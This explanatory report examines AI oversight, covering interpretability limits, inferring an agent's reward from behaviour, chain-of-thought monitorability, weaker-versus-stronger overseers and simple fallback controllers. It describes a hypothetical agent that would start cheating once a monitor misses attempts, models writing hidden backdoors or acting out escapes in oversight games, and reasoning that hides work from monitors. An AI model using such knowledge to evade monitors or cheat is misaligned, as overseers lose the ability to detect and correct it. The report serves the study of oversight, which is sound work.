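Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a standard test can mislead. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons the values they took for other capitals, the answer barely changed. The model needed the neurons to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. An auditor who ran only the first test might conclude that they hold what the model knows about, say, Paris.

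### Circuits with a guarantee

One response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that turn up reliably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start with a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and any method for finding circuits. They delete each example with a probability of, say, 60%, run the method on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A neuron stays in the final circuit only if it appears in nearly all the runs. If p is the probability of deletion and τ the share of runs required, the circuit is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, not to change when someone adds, removes or swaps up to

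log(1.5 − τ) / log p

examples, rounded down. With p at 0.6 and τ at 0.95, this comes to just one example. Raising p to 0.9 would cover five, but each run would then have only a tenth of the examples to work with.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. In GPT-2 small, they did three language tasks perfectly with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In an image model, they kept 34% of the components instead of 70% and were 95% accurate instead of 83%.

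The accuracy of the image circuits offers limited reassurance. The researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own subject, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The circuits also outperformed the whole model, which scored only 78%, and a circuit that outperforms its model is a poor guide to why the model makes mistakes. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so two auditors who use different methods for finding circuits could obtain certified circuits that disagree.

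### Inferring goals from behaviour

An overseer may care more about an AI agent's goals than about its circuits. Inverse reinforcement learning methods use an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) relates this to the problem in economics of inferring preferences from a series of choices, and treats the ambiguity in both as a failure of identification.

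Suppose an agent can either do a task honestly, for a reward of 0, or cheat, and a monitor catches every attempt to cheat. Under reward function A, cheating is worth −1 whether or not the monitor catches it. Under reward function B, cheating is worth 4, but being caught costs 5, which also comes to −1. An agent with either function will behave in the same way for as long as the monitor works perfectly. If the monitor starts to miss half of the attempts, cheating is still worth −1 under A, but under B it is worth

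4 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5

The overseer most needs to know which function the agent has, and watching it under a perfect monitor cannot reveal this.

Rewards can also differ in timing. If an agent receives an extra reward on reaching a certain stage and later gives up an equivalent amount, its best course of action is unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a standard model of an agent that usually but not always picks the better option, two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour can differ only in these two ways.

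*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of an agent's optimal behaviour in one setting does not identify its rewards. Observing the agent in settings where the same actions have sufficiently different effects can identify them, up to a constant that does not affect its choices. The overseer in the example could lower the monitor's detection rate in a test and see whether the agent starts to cheat. But an agent that recognises the test may respond to the chance of being caught in the test rather than to the lower rate the overseer has set. The methods also assume that the agent pursues a stable reward function in a known way, which may not be true of a language model.

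### Predictions that do not need the parameters

Some predictions are reliable even if the rewards behind them are unknown. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the exact conditions for this in a broad class of economic models.

In one example, a firm decides each year whether to be active in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost for each further year, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. An economist who sees only the firm's variable profits and choices cannot identify all three amounts. The usual solution is to assume one of them is zero. The table compares the true amounts with the estimates under two such assumptions, and also gives the chance that a firm outside the market enters when demand is at its middle level.

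| | Truth | Assuming no scrap value | Assuming no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entry now | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| With a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| With a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |

All three columns fit the firm's past choices because the differences between them cancel out once we account for when each payment is made. The firm values money a year from now at 95% of money today. If we add k to the scrap value and 0.95k to the entry cost, a firm that enters and leaves a year later is no better or worse off. A firm that stays longer has to wait for the extra k, which costs it 0.05k a year, so we subtract 0.05k from the fixed cost to offset this. Setting k to 110 turns the first column into the third.

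A subsidy of 0.9 adds the same known amount to the value of entering in every column, so the predictions agree. The value of a 10% subsidy depends on the entry cost. It is 0.9 in the first column and 11.35 in the third, but in the second column the entry cost is negative, so the subsidy acts as a small tax.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that a policy's effect on behaviour is always identified when the policy adds a known amount to a payoff or removes an option without changing how the others work. The effect usually isn't identified when the policy changes some payoffs by a percentage or changes how actions lead to outcomes, unless the economist can defend further assumptions. The same distinction applies to the agent that might cheat. A penalty of 2 for every attempt, caught or not, would lower the value of cheating from −1 to −3 under both reward functions, so the overseer can predict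 its effect. A less reliable monitor would change how actions lead to outcomes, so its effect depends on which reward function is the true one.

The distinction also matters with real data. Two versions of a model of how American farmers use their land were fitted, one assuming that certain costs were zero and the other using land prices to estimate them. Both predicted that a lasting 1% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 0.57%. But for a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, one version predicted more cropland and the other less.

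When the answer isn't identified, an analyst may still be able to narrow it down. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to calculate the lowest and highest values of an outcome consistent with the data and the assumptions (*Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*). If a policy is worthwhile at both ends of the range, a regulator can approve it without knowing which value is right.

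### What an overseer can ask for

An overseer therefore needs only an answer to its question that every acceptable account of the AI system shares, not a unique account of the whole system. A health ministry that knows only the epidemic's growth rate can plan next week's hospital beds, because every pair of β and D that fits that rate gives the same forecast for next week, but it can't plan for the peak, where the forecasts differ.

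Current methods can settle narrow questions about particular cases. If changing only the postcode in an applicant's file changes a model's decision, any correct account of the model has to include that fact. Yavuz's experiments also establish that changing certain neurons changes a particular answer, whatever else is true of the model.

Broader questions are harder because nobody can list every possible circuit in a large language model, as Méloux and colleagues could for a network with a few neurons. Economists can write down every model they are willing to consider and prove what those models have in common, but an overseer can only sample the acceptable accounts, for instance by having several analysts use different methods. Mahale proposes listing the settings that a competent analyst could defend and accepting a statement only if a large enough share of them, such as 80%, leads to it.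 The most common statement about GPT-2 small reached only 41%. Even a statement that passes could be wrong if all the methods have the same flaw. A company that draws up its own list could also choose settings that agree, so a regulator would do better to set the list itself.

No present method can show that the mechanisms found in a large model are the only ones that matter. Suppose an auditor finds a harmless circuit that accounts for nearly all the decisions of an AI system that reviews software. A different part of the model might still cause it to approve dangerous code that contains some rare phrase. This is the most serious gap for an overseer worried about rare and severe failures.

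Explanations that aren't unique can still be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. They suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict or control a model. An auditor can also use a doubtful explanation as a lead. Anani and colleagues found that many of the neurons their method had dropped from a circuit for digital watches responded to hands and wrists. An auditor could test this by showing the model photographs of bare wrists. If the model detects a watch, the fault is real, even if many other circuits would have explained the model equally well. If it doesn't, the auditor has found no sign of that fault but has learned little about any others.

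## What does a weaker but more auditable AI overseer cost?

No current method can fully explain how a large AI model works, so a laboratory might prefer a weaker AI overseer that is easier to check. That overseer may need more computing power to do the same work, and it may miss problems that a stronger one would catch.

Few experiments directly measure what is lost by using a weaker but more auditable overseer. In some experiments, the auditable model is the system being overseen rather than the overseer. Others use a weak overseer that is as opaque as any other language model.

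### Lost capability

One way to get an auditable model is to train it to be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. People inspected these models but did not use them as overseers, although a laboratory could in principle use one that way.

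Ordinary transformers are hard to read partly because each neuron has many connections and may take part in unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They lowered the number they kept over the first half of training until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

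The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without letting its performance fall below a fixed level. The circuits left in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and one sparse model needed nine connections for this. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another distinguished single marks from double ones, and a third component copied this information to the end of the text.

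Reading a circuit can reveal faults that an accuracy test would miss. Another sparse model had to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and closed two if the average was high enough. If the cut-off were 0.075, the model would be right when two opening brackets appeared among 20 words and symbols, an average of 0.1, but would wrongly close only one when they appeared among 40, an average of 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that very long lists would cause this error, and their tests confirmed it. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

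Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. If a laboratory spends $10,000 a month running a dense overseer, a similarly capable sparse one would cost $1 million to $10 million a month. For $10,000 a month, the laboratory would have to accept a much less capable sparse overseer.

A larger budget would not remove the limit on size. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the models easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger models did better on both counts, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, but they do not expect their method to produce readable frontier models. Reading was also slow, taking about a day for each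 of three circuits chosen because they looked simple.

A laboratory might avoid the loss of capability by using a sparse model only to explain a dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model to mirror a dense model layer by layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second, similar test worked less well. The laboratory would still have to show that the sparse model describes the dense model accurately.

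Even a sparse model's own circuits can mislead, because the method that extracts them can find a circuit for something the model does not do. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main result on models trained on simple stories, then tested the extraction method. In one test, the circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", a rule that makes no sense in the sentences used. Drori still found a circuit of about 30 parts that obeyed the rule more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for a circuit that chose correctly between "he" and "she".

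In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her" or "him". Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the circuits picked the pronoun that did not fit the second name. This works for Rita and Leo but always fails for Rita and Mia. The full model was right about 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so an auditor who trusted such a circuit would misjudge how the model handles those sentences.

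Drori blames the extraction method, not sparse training. Drori also set each removed part to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing it at its average value, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori suspects that using averages would have described the model more accurately, but it would have taken about 100 parts to explain the choice between "he" and "she".

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. For example, one weight mattered at the Python keywords "import" and "from". A rule passed if it accounted for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights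 in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Some may have a role that such simple rules cannot express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Extra computing

An overseer can also check a language model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see. Here the auditable model is the one being overseen, and the monitor is another language model.

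OpenAI built 13 tests of three types. In the first type, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to determine from the reasoning whether the hint affected the answer. The second type uses problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the third type, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

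The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing, and one that decides by coin toss scores about 0.25.

To see how size affects monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing for the largest as for the smallest. It then gave them all the same additional training in maths, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This may be because a large model does more computing for each word it writes, so it can do more of the work without writing it down.

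OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two different drawbacks of switching to a smaller, more auditable model. The first is extra computing. Suppose the computing needed per word is proportional to the model's size, and a model with 100 billion weights gets 80% of problems right by writing 1,000 words. If a model with 10 billion weights needs 30,000 words to do as well, it uses three times as much computing. The second drawback is lost capability. With that much computing, the large model could have written 3,000 words and might have got 82% right, so the laboratory gives up 2 percentage points by choosing the small one.

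Those numbers are only an illustration. OpenAI describes the actual loss of capability as slight and the gain in monitorability as much larger, but gives no overall figure. If OpenAI is right, relying on readable reasoning sacrifices far less capability than using a sparse network, although the monitor has access only to what the model writes, not to what it computes.

The evidence for this trade is still limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. OpenAI measured capability on familiar kinds of problems, so the small model might fall further behind under new conditions. It also did not account for speed, and a model that writes 30 times as much may be too slow for some uses.

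A laboratory can also use the extra computing for the overseer. OpenAI found that a monitor predicted behaviour better when it reasoned for longer, and that it improved faster when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the 2026 conference version of this work, reports that longer reasoning also helps a weak monitor oversee a strong agent.

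Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, especially when the overseen model had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit came from reading the model's new reasoning rather than its replies. The laboratory could save money by asking such questions only about cases that look suspicious.

### Does the written reasoning show what the model computed?

Readable reasoning justifies accepting a weaker model only if the reasoning is informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. But a model could write a clear and complete argument for an answer it actually took from a hint. Emmons and colleagues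 warn that developers also need tests against models that deliberately evade monitoring.

OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied this in two small models and found that the gain depended on the training data. Within 300 steps, the monitorability score rose by up to 0.17 on average when the models practised following detailed instructions, but only by up to 0.06 when they practised science questions. The gains did not consistently coincide with better performance on the tasks.

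The models with higher monitorability scores had become less varied in their responses and gave more weight to the question, but they did not rely more on their written reasoning. Such changes can make a model easier for a monitor to predict even if its reasoning has no more influence on the answer than before. An overseer who wants to know why a model acted, and not just what it will do, should not rely on the monitorability score alone.

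Conversely, a monitor can fail even when the reasoning seems to reflect the computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in code. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied the written step of identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is weak evidence that the written step reflected something that influenced the answer.

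A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning and the right answer. They chose the right label only 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across the analyses of three different models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. A human expert with the same materials agreed much better with the original human labels, so the materials contained useful information.

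### Missed problems

The disadvantages of a weak monitor are easier to study in games, where it is clear whether the overseer has succeeded. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play an overseer against an opponent that tries to get past it. The overseers were ordinary language models, no easier to audit than their opponents, so the results show the disadvantage of a weaker overseer but not any benefit that auditability might bring.

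Engels and colleagues measured strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the opponent's rating is higher by some gap, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

This is 50% for equal players, 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400. The measure of general ability was ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap there means voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

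A model that people like to talk to is not necessarily a good overseer, so the researchers also rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent in four games. They worked out how these ratings rise with general ability and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
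| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest result, 51.7%, but that is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. A player who acts at random almost never wins the other games, so their lower results mean more.

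The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. More stages make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a game gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the overseer wins 50% of the time. If that gap is split into two stages of 200 points, the chance of winning is 76% for each stage and 58% for both. With four stages of 100 points, the chance rises to 85% for each stage but falls to 52% for all four.

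How much an overseer loses by being weaker also depends on the task. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the opponent more than the overseer, because stronger models more often wrote hidden faults that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those from weaker models, so the opponent's advantage may stop growing once every model can write working faults.

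These games are too simple for a laboratory to use 10% as an estimate of how often its reviewer would catch an attack. People could often spot the hidden faults easily, and a model that acts out an escape in a game may not be able to carry out a real one. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The large differences between the games are a good reason for the laboratory to test its overseer on the task it will do.

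The weaker overseer may also be a person. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions and let them discuss these with GPT-4, which answered correctly 75% of the time. Some people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

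Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that these people probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

### When a weaker checker catches more

A reviewer has to catch the mistakes that a particular system makes, and its general ability only roughly predicts how many it will catch. Suppose an AI programmer makes 100 dangerous mistakes. A strong reviewer catches 90% of such mistakes in most code, but only 60% of the programmer's, because it learned from much the same data as the programmer. A weaker reviewer of a different kind catches 75% of both, so it misses 25 of the programmer's mistakes, compared with 40 for the strong reviewer.

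Language models share many errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, models that erred independently would agree about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend that year, and found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

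Li and colleagues' jury may have had this problem. According to one analysis, null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in a computer's memory, had made a program set aside too little space for a copy. All three jurors accepted this claim, which was wrong because the copying functions stopped at the same null character as the function that measured the text. The jurors were all OpenAI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated judges. But Li and colleagues did not test a more varied jury, so nobody knows whether one would have caught the mistake.

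Models also share some preferences on questions with no agreed right answer. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked models which direction a research project should take next. Several models shared some of the choices that differed from those of the project's human authors. The human authors were not necessarily right, so this is evidence of similar judgement, not shared error.

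These findings favour a weaker checker only if its mistakes differ from the stronger model's. A smaller model from the same company may share the larger one's errors and add more of its own. A model with an unusual design, such as a sparse transformer, may not make different mistakes either. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models largely had trouble with the same words and symbols.

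A stronger checker may also be no better at tasks whose results are hard to verify. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair they preferred. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

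With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. The newer models may therefore have done worse than Fable 5 by chance, but there is no sign that they did better. A reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web access. The people and the model might both judge better with more time and information.

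*rTaste* (2026) tested AI agents, including some based on GPT-6 Astra, that read a new paper and proposed experiments. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at writing them. A laboratory that needs an overseer to judge such proposals may lose little by choosing a weaker model, but only because the stronger one is not good at judging them either.

### Weakness as a safeguard

A weaker overseer can also be safer, because it can do less harm if it is misaligned. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training.

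The review did not deal specifically with overseers, but similar reasoning applies to them. A weak overseer is less likely to be able to sustain a deception over many decisions or recognise a test. Some safety protocols rely on this by using a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger model that developers don't trust.

However, even a very weak overseer can do harm if it has the power to approve decisions, because approving a dangerous change to a company's software takes no more skill than approving a safe one. The laboratory therefore has to be able to inspect or thoroughly test even a weak overseer.

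METR's argument is also about a model's absolute capability, while a weaker overseer is weak only relative to the best model available. If a laboratory always uses last year's best model as its overseer, the overseer will become more capable every year, and its weakness will protect the laboratory less. The laboratory could keep the same overseer for longer, but the gap between the overseer and the systems it checks would grow, and it would probably miss more of their mistakes.

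## How are simple and complex models combined in practice, and what do regulators require?

An overseer can use both a strong model and a weaker one if each can do a different job. Control engineers have combined models this way for decades, and the kidney researchers did so in 2026. Regulators mostly let organisations choose which models they use, and ask for tests or explanations but not for simplicity.

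### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published a paper on how to use a complex controller without having to trust it. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Sha's design, Simplex, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sorting a list is an easy case. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that someone has proved correct. Each time the fast program finishes, a checker tests whether the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails or the fast program exceeds a time limit, the slow program sorts the original list. The company always gets a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does.

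A machine that moves can't undo a mistake in this way, so a monitor has to step in while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose that a neural network drives a vehicle towards a barrier, and that the simple controller only brakes. Let v be the speed, d the distance to the barrier and b the rate at which the brakes slow the vehicle. The monitor checks every T seconds, and the network can accelerate at a rate of at most a between checks. The monitor must hand over to the brakes as soon as

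d < vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms give the furthest the vehicle could travel before the next check. The last term gives the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with b at 5, a at 2 and a check every tenth of a second, the monitor hands over at 42.8 metres. The vehicle could stop in 40 metres, so the delay between checks makes the handover happen less than 3 metres earlier.

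For more complex machines, engineers look for a function V of the machine's state that falls whenever the simple controller is running. They then choose a limit c such that every state with V below c is physically safe. If the simple controller takes over inside this region, the machine stays there, so the monitor only has to switch to the simple controller before V reaches c.

The engineers must prove that the simple controller can recover from every state in the region, and that the monitor hands over control early enough to allow for delays and faulty readings. They must also show that the complex controller cannot block the handover, for instance by overwriting the monitor's memory. They do not have to prove anything about the neural network's decisions.

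These proofs depend on a structural model of the machine, and that model can be wrong. If rain lowers b from 5 to 3, a vehicle that starts braking 42.8 metres from the barrier will hit it at about 12 metres per second. The engineers could assume wet brakes from the start, but then the monitor would interrupt the network much more often on dry days.

Sha also used reliability arithmetic to argue for a simple core. Foo summarises the argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* as saying that a dependable core matters more than having many versions of a program. The standard formula for the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing is e^(−λt), where λ is its failure rate. If λ equals the program's complexity divided by the effort spent on it, a program with a complexity of 1 and 10 units of effort has a 90% chance of getting through one unit of time. If three teams split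 the same effort and the system follows the majority, each program has a 74% chance and the majority only 83%. A core with a complexity of 0.2 that receives half the effort has a 96% chance, and it protects the system even if the complex program always fails. The 83% holds only if the three programs fail independently, which language models often do not.

The US Air Force has used a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot is the complex controller in this arrangement, and may be unconscious when the system takes over. The air force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

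Nvidia's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a looser version of this arrangement. It runs a conventional driving program beside a neural network, and another component decides which one the car follows. This decision is harder than the F-16 monitor's, because no map shows whether the network has interpreted a busy junction correctly.

Simplex needs a safe fallback, and many decisions have none. When a donor kidney looks hard to place, neither keeping to the queue nor bypassing it is safe by default. A company that uses an AI model to review software changes could fall back on rejecting all of them, which is usually safe but not when a change is an urgent security fix.

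The design also requires that detecting danger be easier than doing the complex system's task. Checking that a list is in order takes far less work than sorting it, but detecting a dangerous change to a program can be as hard as reviewing the program. A monitor for an AI reviewer would therefore need most of the ability that the company wanted to avoid trusting. A monitor also guards only against the dangers that its engineers defined, so a vehicle that is kept from hitting a barrier may still take its passengers to the wrong place.

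### Rules for clear kidneys, a complex model for the rest

Pollack and colleagues reversed the arrangement. In their system the simple models decide first, and the complex one is the fallback.

Let p be the chance that a transplant centre accepts a kidney within 100 offers. Keeping a kidney in the queue when nobody will accept it in time has a cost of 1, since the kidney may go to waste. Bypassing the queue for a kidney that would have found a taker has a cost of β. The expected costs are

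keep in the queue: 1 − p

bypass the queue: βp

These are equal when p = 1 / (1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, which puts the threshold at two-thirds.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the researchers used a separate set of records to count how often centres had accepted the kidneys matching each rule, then calculated a 99% confidence interval. A rule certifies keeping the kidney in the queue if the whole interval lies above two-thirds, certifies bypassing the queue if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise abstains. Suppose centres accepted 75% of the kidneys that match a rule. With 100 kidneys, the interval runs from 63% to 84%, so the rule abstains. With 1,000, it runs from 71% to 78%, so the rule certifies keeping the kidney in the queue.

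The rules come from two models, the single decision tree and a set of 80 rules that the researchers extracted from a random forest. If a kidney matches several of the forest's rules, they must all certify the same action. If both models certify the same action, or only one certifies an action, the system follows it. If the models disagree or both abstain, the system defers the case. The researchers intend people to review deferred cases, but in the study XGBoost decided them.

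| Kidneys | Share of test set | Accuracy: rules | Accuracy: XGBoost | Average cost: rules | Average cost: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models certify the same action | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree certifies | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the forest's rules certify | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | none | 70.4% | none | 0.202 |
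| All, with XGBoost deciding deferred kidneys | 100% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

Overall, the combined system costs about 9% more than using XGBoost for everything. Where both models certify the same action, the rules perform almost as well as XGBoost, so an overseer loses very little by using decisions that people can read.

A rule with 99% confidence behind it can lead to decisions that are right only 56.5% of the time, because the confidence applies to which action has the lower expected loss, not to what will happen to a particular kidney. If p is 60%, a centre would accept the kidney in six cases out of ten, but bypassing the queue still has the lower expected loss, at 0.3 compared with 0.4 for keeping the kidney in it.

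That does not justify the whole gap, because XGBoost did better on the same kidneys at lower cost. About two-thirds of the combined system's extra cost comes from kidneys that only one model certified. If XGBoost decided these in addition to the deferred ones, the figures in the table imply an accuracy of about 81.2% and an average cost of 0.135. XGBoost would then decide 21% of the kidneys instead of 6.5%. An overseer who is willing to use XGBoost at all would probably prefer this version. If people had to review every deferred case, the extra work might not be worth it.

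XGBoost was also more accurate on the deferred kidneys than on those that only one model certified. A complex model may therefore have found patterns in the deferred cases that the rules missed. But no doctors took part in the study, so it cannot show whether they would do better or worse than XGBoost on these cases.

The average cost does not show a loss that matters to patients. Transplant centres had discarded 2,738 kidneys in the test set that were not in the highest-risk group. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of these for faster placement, and the combined system would have flagged 1,920, which is 159 fewer. The project was meant to save kidneys like these, but nobody knows how many of the 159 would have reached a patient.

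An expert review of the rules would also increase deferrals. If a hospital accepted every objection that the researchers' AI agent raised, the system could still decide 81% of the kidneys automatically. The agent's objections affected 32% of the kidneys that only one model had certified, compared with 10% of those that both models had certified.

### Keeping a theory and learning its parts

Simplex and the kidney system divide cases between two models. Researchers can also combine theory and a neural network in one model. In the hybrids Liang describes, machine learning recovers the basic parts of an economic model, and the theory determines how those parts produce an outcome.

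Prospect theory is a convenient example. In a common version, the value of a lottery is the sum, over its prizes, of

w(probability of the prize) × u(prize)

The curve u describes how much people care about an amount of money, and w describes how they misjudge probabilities. Economists usually choose a formula for each curve, such as u(z) = z^a, and estimate one or two parameters. In neural prospect theory, a network learns the shape of each curve from data, but the model still has to multiply and add them in the same way. A person can then plot and read both curves.

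In 2021 Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues tried this on people's choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles. Neural prospect theory predicted the choices better than versions with hand-picked curves. A network not constrained by the theory did better still, which showed that the theory's structure was missing something. A model that switched between two versions of each curve, depending on the gambles, predicted choices almost as well as the unconstrained network and was still fairly easy to understand.

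The structure that a hybrid keeps can help it with unfamiliar cases. The decision tree predicted a value of $3 for the earlier lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. If the weights add up to 1 and u always rises with the prize, any such hybrid must give a value between $10 and $20. But if the training data contain no prize above $10, they do not determine u(20), so the hybrid's exact prediction within that range is a guess. Ordinary prospect theory gives a definite answer because its formula also covers larger prizes, but that answer is accurate only if the formula holds for them.

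Hybrids can also be readable without being identified. Suppose every lottery in the data pays a single prize z with probability p and nothing otherwise. People then value it at the sure payment y for which u(y) = w(p) × u(z), where u is the value they place on money and w is the weight they give to a probability. Squaring both u and w leaves y unchanged, so the data can't separate dislike of risk from misjudgment of probabilities. Two analysts could plot different curves from models that fit equally well. Data on lotteries with two prizes can separate the two effects.

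### What the rules demand

Basel's limits on internal models push banks towards simpler methods for some loans. The other main rules and commitments do not require a simple model.

| Rule | Simple model | Explanation | Evidence of testing | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on bank models, April 2026 | No | Optional, as one way to check a model | Yes | No |
| US examiners' framework for generative AI in banks, November 2026 | No | One factor to consider | One factor to consider | No |
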